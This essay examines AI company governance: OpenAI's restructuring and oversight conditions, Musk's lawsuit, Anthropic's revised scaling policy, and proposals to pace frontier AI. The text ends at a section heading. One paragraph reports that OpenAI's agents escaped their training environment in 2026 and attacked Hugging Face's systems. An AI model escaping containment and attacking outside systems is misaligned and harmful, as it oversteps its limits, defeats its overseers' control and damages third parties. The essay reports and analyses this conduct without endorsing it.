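Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners and can't offer investors a share of its profits, which became a problem as the cost of training AI models rose. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. With a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

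The cap cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became spectacularly valuable. Greg Brockman, now its president, wrote at the time that all but a fraction of the value would then be "returned to the world", according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* in the newsletter Obsolete. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI. Microsoft, a major investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market.

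### Why the board couldn't keep Altman out

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent owed their duty to its mission and didn't need investors' permission to dismiss Altman. They dismissed him on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and some investors considered suing the board.

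The directors controlled OpenAI as a legal entity, but much of its value lay in what its employees knew, and Microsoft had both the computers and a licence to much of the technology. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left governing a company with almost no staff while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say. So even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

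The episode showed that a board's power to overrule management is of little use if using it makes everyone leave. But a board won't necessarily lose every such fight. These directors had removed a popular leader and explained very little, and a rich employer was ready to hire the entire staff. A board that held back one model for two months and published its reasons would be asking employees to put up with much less.

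### The plan to leave the nonprofit behind

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object.

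OpenAI's published plan gives a rare indication of what a company would have done without a binding commitment. Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and outside advocates who had campaigned against the restructuring, compared the plan with the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025):

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
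| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors; can veto decisions on safety |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

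An ordinary company could have reorganised without asking a charity regulator. OpenAI had to negotiate with the attorneys general because its founders had chosen a nonprofit ten years earlier, when they gave up little by doing so. OpenAI was also under pressure from a lawsuit by Musk and open letters signed by former employees, and it may have asked for more than it expected to get.

The attorneys general did not make OpenAI keep its caps on investors' profits. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with several AGI companies. Obsolete suggests that investors fought to remove the caps because their returns now had a real chance of reaching them. In one very optimistic scenario based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would receive less than 1% of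 that, and most of the rest would go to the nonprofit. A 26% stake would instead give the nonprofit about $8 trillion, before any extra shares or dilution.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions in detail, and Delaware's are nearly the same. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors too, with two thirds of the votes, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes. The foundation would still choose the replacement.

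The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own danger thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings. A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Outsiders can't easily judge the scope of that right, because it follows "current practice" and a September 2024 board document that OpenAI hasn't published.

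Not For Private Gain doubted that a few part-time directors without full-time staff and expert advisers could oversee a company with thousands of employees. The memorandum does not require the foundation to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the first year, claims that it does. The memorandum does require the PBC to lend the foundation, free of charge, any people and technology the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. A shortage of staff would therefore be largely the foundation's choice.

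The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a sale of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a serious reduction in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to examine the proposal and bill the foundation for them. The notice gives the state time to ask a court for an order, but not a veto. Senior PBC staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year.

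One condition requires the PBC to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Charter contains OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to assist it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this requirement one of the key concessions. Altman's five principles of April 2026 leave the promise out, but he can't cancel the memorandum on his own, because it ends only if both sides consent in writing. The promise is still weaker than it would be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

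### A duty to ignore profit

The most unusual condition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI wrote this rule into the PBC's certificate.

Suppose a two-month delay would make a new model safer but cost the company $3 billion. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must weigh the public benefit against the shareholders' loss, and can lawfully decide that $3 billion is too much. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation bars its directors from considering the shareholders' loss. They would break this rule if they released the model to save the money, however carefully they deliberated. An investor who sued them for choosing the delay would have a weak case for the same reason.

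But the rule forbids only one reason for a decision, and directors can often find another. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director could argue in good faith that a delay would let a more reckless company take the lead, or that the $3 billion would pay for safety research. It would be hard to prove that the director was really thinking about the share price. The *Report Card* also objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, although Jennings's office still describes the mission as including AGI's safe development.

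The rule doesn't explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example: OpenAI's directors may weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to oppose a safety law, but not when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 its OpenAI shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a release cut the value of those holdings by 10%, the foundation would lose about 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. The foundation's right to extra shares may worsen its conflict of interest, because that right pays out only if OpenAI's value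 rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

### Who can take OpenAI to court

An ordinary PBC answers only to its shareholders for how it treats the public. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can also act, without owning shares. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, either state could sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duty. California can also enforce its memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. A user harmed by a model could not enforce these conditions but might have other claims.

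OpenAI has argued that this supervision belongs to the states. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2026) objected that his demands would displace the attorneys general, who had spent over a year reviewing the restructuring. It added that under California law only a fellow director, a sufficient number of a nonprofit's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. OpenAI would find it awkward to deny the states' authority if one of them sued.

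But both attorneys general are elected and have other interests to consider. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first condition keeps the company's headquarters there. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave if it didn't get its restructuring, although Altman told Bonta that it wouldn't threaten to leave. An official who has just negotiated to keep a large employer may hesitate to sue it.

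In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident could show how willing California is to act. The *Report Card* notes that Bonta's office has announced an investigation. An investigation costs the state much less than a lawsuit, but Bonta also has a standing right to question OpenAI's executives every quarter, and few companies are investigated by an official with that power.

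### Did OpenAI separate the two boards?

When the restructuring closed, the foundation and the PBC had the same directors except for Kolter, who served only on the foundation's board. The power to dismiss the PBC's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year, until October 28, 2026, to have a second director who did not also serve on the PBC's board.

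OpenAI met the deadline with seven weeks to spare. On September 9 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and the safety committee, but he did not join the PBC's board. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the condition, which required two foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the PBC's board. California's version is ambiguous because it requires "at least one current" foundation director besides Kolter. If "current" meant someone already on the foundation's board in October 2025, an existing director would have had to give up a PBC seat, and adding a newcomer wouldn't count. Even the *Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, treats the requirement as met.

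The foundation's board is still only slightly separate from the PBC's. Nine of its 11 directors sit on both, so every safety committee member other than Kolter and Christiano also has duties to the PBC. The nine include two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

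Christiano gives the committee a member who takes the danger very seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. But the appointment came amid an uproar over the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI badly needed a credible name. The deadline and the bad publicity both gave the company reason to appoint him, so it's hard to say how much the condition alone achieved.

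### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its original mission. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a business to enrich themselves. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control of the organisation himself, had left when he didn't get it, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

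Of the 26 claims Musk first made, four remained in autumn 2025: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. A charitable trust exists when someone gives money for a stated charitable purpose, and the recipient breaches it by using the money for something else. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that one has no right to. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked the judge to reject all four claims without a trial. She let the case go ahead, but Musk dropped the fraud claims, as Fudan University noted in a summary of the case. Only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment reached the jury.

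Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Until April 2026 he had sought the money for himself. He then asked for it to go to the nonprofit, and for Altman to be removed. OpenAI objected that the judge had already barred Musk from suing on the nonprofit's behalf.

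The trial's outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late, since his direct donations had ended in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary had existed since 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

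On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they never got past the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer called the decision "substantive", saying it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). Gonzalez Rogers thought plenty of evidence supported the jury's finding, which would make it hard to overturn.

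The jury did not need to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The attorneys general could have asked a court to decide, but they negotiated instead, and California had also declined to join Musk's lawsuit. A donor may eventually win such a case, but Musk lost despite having ample money for lawyers. In practice, the public has to rely on the two states to enforce OpenAI's founding promise.

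### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Critics consider the foundation's control largely nominal, and their best evidence is the overlap between the boards. Directors who spend most of their time on a company that is raising money and preparing to sell shares will probably come to see its success as the mission. Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation's power over appointments would then chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to prevent a takeover by Musk.

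The directors' outside interests add to the doubt. California requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the original eight directors who plausibly didn't qualify: Altman, who is an employee, and three others who ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. By that count, independent directors were not a majority. According to the *Report Card*, about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares.

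The attorneys general see the outcome as a success. Jennings said OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he had expected. He thought the overlap mattered less because foundation directors owe the mission a legal duty that the states can enforce. Not For Private Gain, despite its objections, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan. It said the states might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, since they now have specific terms and regular meetings at which to check them.

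Markov's argument is persuasive on the law, but it depends on the states finding out why the directors made a decision. Nine people who sit on both boards can approve a release to benefit the PBC and give the foundation's mission as their reason. Not For Private Gain therefore called on the attorneys general to require records, written at the time of each important safety decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. The memorandum entitles California to timely information about OpenAI's operations but doesn't mention such records.

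The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release over management's objections. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but managers can hold back a model themselves, so that decision alone doesn't show that the committee used its power. If the committee does use it, the directors will have a firmer legal position than the board had in 2023, and two states can defend that position in court, although their attorneys general can't stop engineers from leaving.

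## What is a safety policy worth if the company can rewrite it?

OpenAI needs California's consent to cancel the conditions it accepted in 2025. But AI companies make many of their promises about dangerous models in safety frameworks, which they can usually rewrite without outside approval. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. In that time it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to stop training a model if the safeguards weren't ready.

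### How the first policy worked

The RSP relied on if-then commitments. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

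Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in technique. The company aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If a model with 1 unit of effective compute showed no warning signs, the danger would begin somewhere above 6 units, and the next test would come at 4.

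If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause and investigate. It could resume if the warning turned out to be false and it had written better tests. Otherwise it had to wait until its security was good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model. It also couldn't release a model until experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

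Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. It also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own.

### Early revisions

The promise was never binding, because the board only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. Anthropic first made big changes in October 2024, after reviewing the policy's first year and finding a few lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work, and dropped the sixfold safety margin because nobody could measure it reliably. Those explanations are reasonable,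 but both changes also made the policy easier to follow.

The same revision widened the exception for emergencies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. From then on, the promise to pause depended on what rivals did, though few readers seem to have noticed.

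Anthropic made two more changes shortly before the rules would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first introduced ASL-3 safeguards. In May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that a catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. The timing looks convenient, but a company also learns most about a rule when it is about to apply it.

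### What changed in 2026

In May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most substantially in its provisions on outside review.

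| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to wait | No general promise, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |
| How rivals affect the rules | Only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic promises to wait only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too | Same as 3.0 |
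| What triggers a pause, or who decides | Tests set in advance | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Same as 3.0 |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Not among the procedural promises | Required in narrow circumstances | Also required if the trust asks for it |
| Who approves changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | Same | Same |

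Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with two lists, one of what the whole industry should do about each dangerous capability and one of what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do. The two can differ greatly. If AI becomes able to automate AI research, the company recommends that developers protect their models against theft by well-equipped state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects, which may or may not achieve that protection.

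Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of them, launching security projects and finishing an internal report on how long to keep users' data. Launching projects is a fairly easy goal to meet, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals.

The Risk Reports are more informative. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an account of how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If it considers the risk high, it must say so even when its rivals' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains such decisions in a structured way.

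A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers couldn't judge the risk themselves. METR examined part of the first report anyway. It saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, so a reader without METR's access could not have checked it properly.

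Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. That gives the trustees some power, though a bad review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. But since the July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required the company to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but the change also leaves fewer people able to notice problems.

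Much now depends on what counts as "highly capable". Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though the policy hadn't strictly required one.

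Under the July wording, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to speed up further. AI could therefore do much of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

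### When would Anthropic still have to wait?

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. It also promises a serious effort to copy any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

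Suppose Anthropic and one very careful rival both have highly capable models, and a careless third company will have one in a month. Anthropic has no obligation to wait, because it doesn't have a clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. One careless company near the front is enough to release it from both promises.

Both promises also don't bind Anthropic unless it has good evidence about its competitors, and companies reveal little about their unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

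### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite on the day it took effect. It had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, but they often didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to prove that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

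Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND says its strictest security standard, designed to stop the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be working with it by the time it needed such measures, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

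The main argument was that if one careful company stops while its rivals go on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Jared Kaplan had this danger in mind when he said that unilateral commitments made little sense. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up before they reached the Sirens because he knew that he would later want to steer towards them. Companies have the same reason to promise a pause before pausing becomes expensive.

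Anthropic already had strong rivals when it wrote the first RSP, and it refused to use their models as an excuse for its own. In version 3.0, released in 2026, it conceded that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and others rushed ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before learning how much it would lose by keeping it.

### Did people rely on it?

Some critics say that Anthropic employees told them the policy was binding. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but the company's public statements could easily have left the same impression. In the first RSP, the company said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It probably meant that they would be hard to meet, not that anyone could enforce them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps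 the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on the RSP will now weaken them without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

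Even so, they came to see the change fairly favourably. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it might then have lost its place among the leading developers. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and introduce other measures. They prefer the third option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

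Anthropic's open revision in February was better than a silent breach, because people who had been relying on a pause could see that they should no longer count on one and could press for laws instead. But even an unreliable promise to pause has some value. If there was a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would honour it, the promise would on average have prevented one in five of the dangerous releases it ruled out. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading company was frightened enough to stop. A Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable but defends carrying on would cause much less alarm.

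Anthropic could also have kept the promise and required the trust's consent, or six months' notice, for any change. It then couldn't have rewritten the rule in the week it wanted to release a model. As things stand, it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Williams and Freund suggest some less demanding improvements, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or requiring the board to approve every model above a certain capability.

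### What the old promise changed while it stood

The old promise probably did affect what Anthropic built. In October 2024, the company published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, seven months before it used them. The plans included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Slower monitoring would look for anything the classifiers had missed, and staff would quickly fix any weaknesses people found.

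Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In this and other borderline cases, it applied the stricter protections without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the RSP made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which led the growing company to take them seriously. Ethics staff at other companies often lacked the authority to impose such requirements when a launch was near. The promise that led to these safeguards no longer stands, but Anthropic now commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

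This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and the company might have built the classifiers anyway, since being blamed for a biological attack would be ruinous. Some competitors have built similar ones, but they may have copied Anthropic or had the same commercial reasons. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have kept a very expensive promise.

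The RSP's influence on other companies is easier to see. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks. Dario Amodei tries to encourage this "race to the top" when he hires. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that this nearly always works.

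So unilateral promises can spread, at least when companies give up little by copying them, which isn't true of a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) also argues, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company trying to lead by example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since he thinks that being ahead gives a company more influence over standards but also speeds up the whole field.

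### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

Other companies had made their promises conditional before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted that it was making an adjustment, judged that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

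OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. It requires that a rival has already released the system, while Anthropic's required only that a rival was on track to reach a threshold. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of some protections might depend on what others did. It presented these protections as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

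Clauses like these can make the whole industry less careful without any company breaking its policy. If one company releases a poorly protected model, a second may relax its rules a little, and a third may then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI can relax its rules only if it stays more protective than the rival, but that limit loosens if the rival's protections weaken.

### "We will slow down if others do"

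A conditional promise can also work in the opposite direction, by committing a company to be more careful when its rivals are. Anthropic took up this idea on June 4, 2026, a few months after its rewrite, when it called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It wouldn't pause alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said a slowdown would be credible only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped.

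More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers then put their names to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan with three parts:

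- Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the access an employee has.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and has since begun working with some. The rest depends on other companies and on governments. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the technology blogger Trent (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all agreed with the essay within hours. Trent suspects that slowing the frontier would mainly protect the companies already there. The three men's quick agreement is weak evidence either way, since it committed them to nothing.

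If every company promises to slow down once the others have, they can all keep that promise without any of them slowing down. According to Lawfare, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers in 2023 to pause large training runs for six months. None did, because none could be confident that the others would follow. One solution is a single agreement that takes effect for everyone on the same day. But rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

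Anthropic has taken some steps alone. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. These are modest steps. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI progress accelerated. A wait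 of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months.

### What verification would take

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether the six-week delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. An evaluator inside the company could compare the announcement with earlier training schedules and check what the computers were doing during the delay.

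A shared slowdown would need more than that. Evaluators would have to confirm that no company had a hidden training run or was using an unreleased model to speed up its research. They would need permission to warn the other companies of a breach without revealing trade secrets. They would also have to work fast. If they caught a company cheating after three weeks, its rivals could respond before it gained more than about three weeks on them. Without evaluators, the rivals might find out only when the finished model appeared months later. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so rivals could bear a three-week loss, but losing several months could decide the race.

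The same evaluators could make the RSP's appendix on competitors more useful. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and for now it mostly has what they choose to publish. If evaluators at every frontier developer could vouch for that developer's safeguards, Anthropic would find it harder to claim it lacked evidence. The companies would also need to agree in advance on what to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not separate decisions to slow down as problems arise.

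China is harder to include. Amodei believes American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long American companies could slow down on their own without losing their lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe could take many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Chinese companies are unlikely to let in American evaluators. One proposed treaty would instead limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use.

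## Which promises can regulators, courts and customers enforce?

A company that can rewrite its safety framework may still have to follow the version in force. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York and the European Union have passed comparable laws. Laws that predate safety frameworks also prohibit companies from misleading the public, investors or customers about safety.

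| Law | Who can act | Largest penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 |
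| California's unfair competition law | The attorney general, other public prosecutors and people who lost money | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Reported inquiry into several AI developers |
| Federal securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Investors' losses, plus fines | Small fines for investment firms that exaggerated their use of AI |
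| Contract law | The customer | Whatever the contract allows, often about a year's fees | No well-known case over a safety framework |

### California's law on safety frameworks

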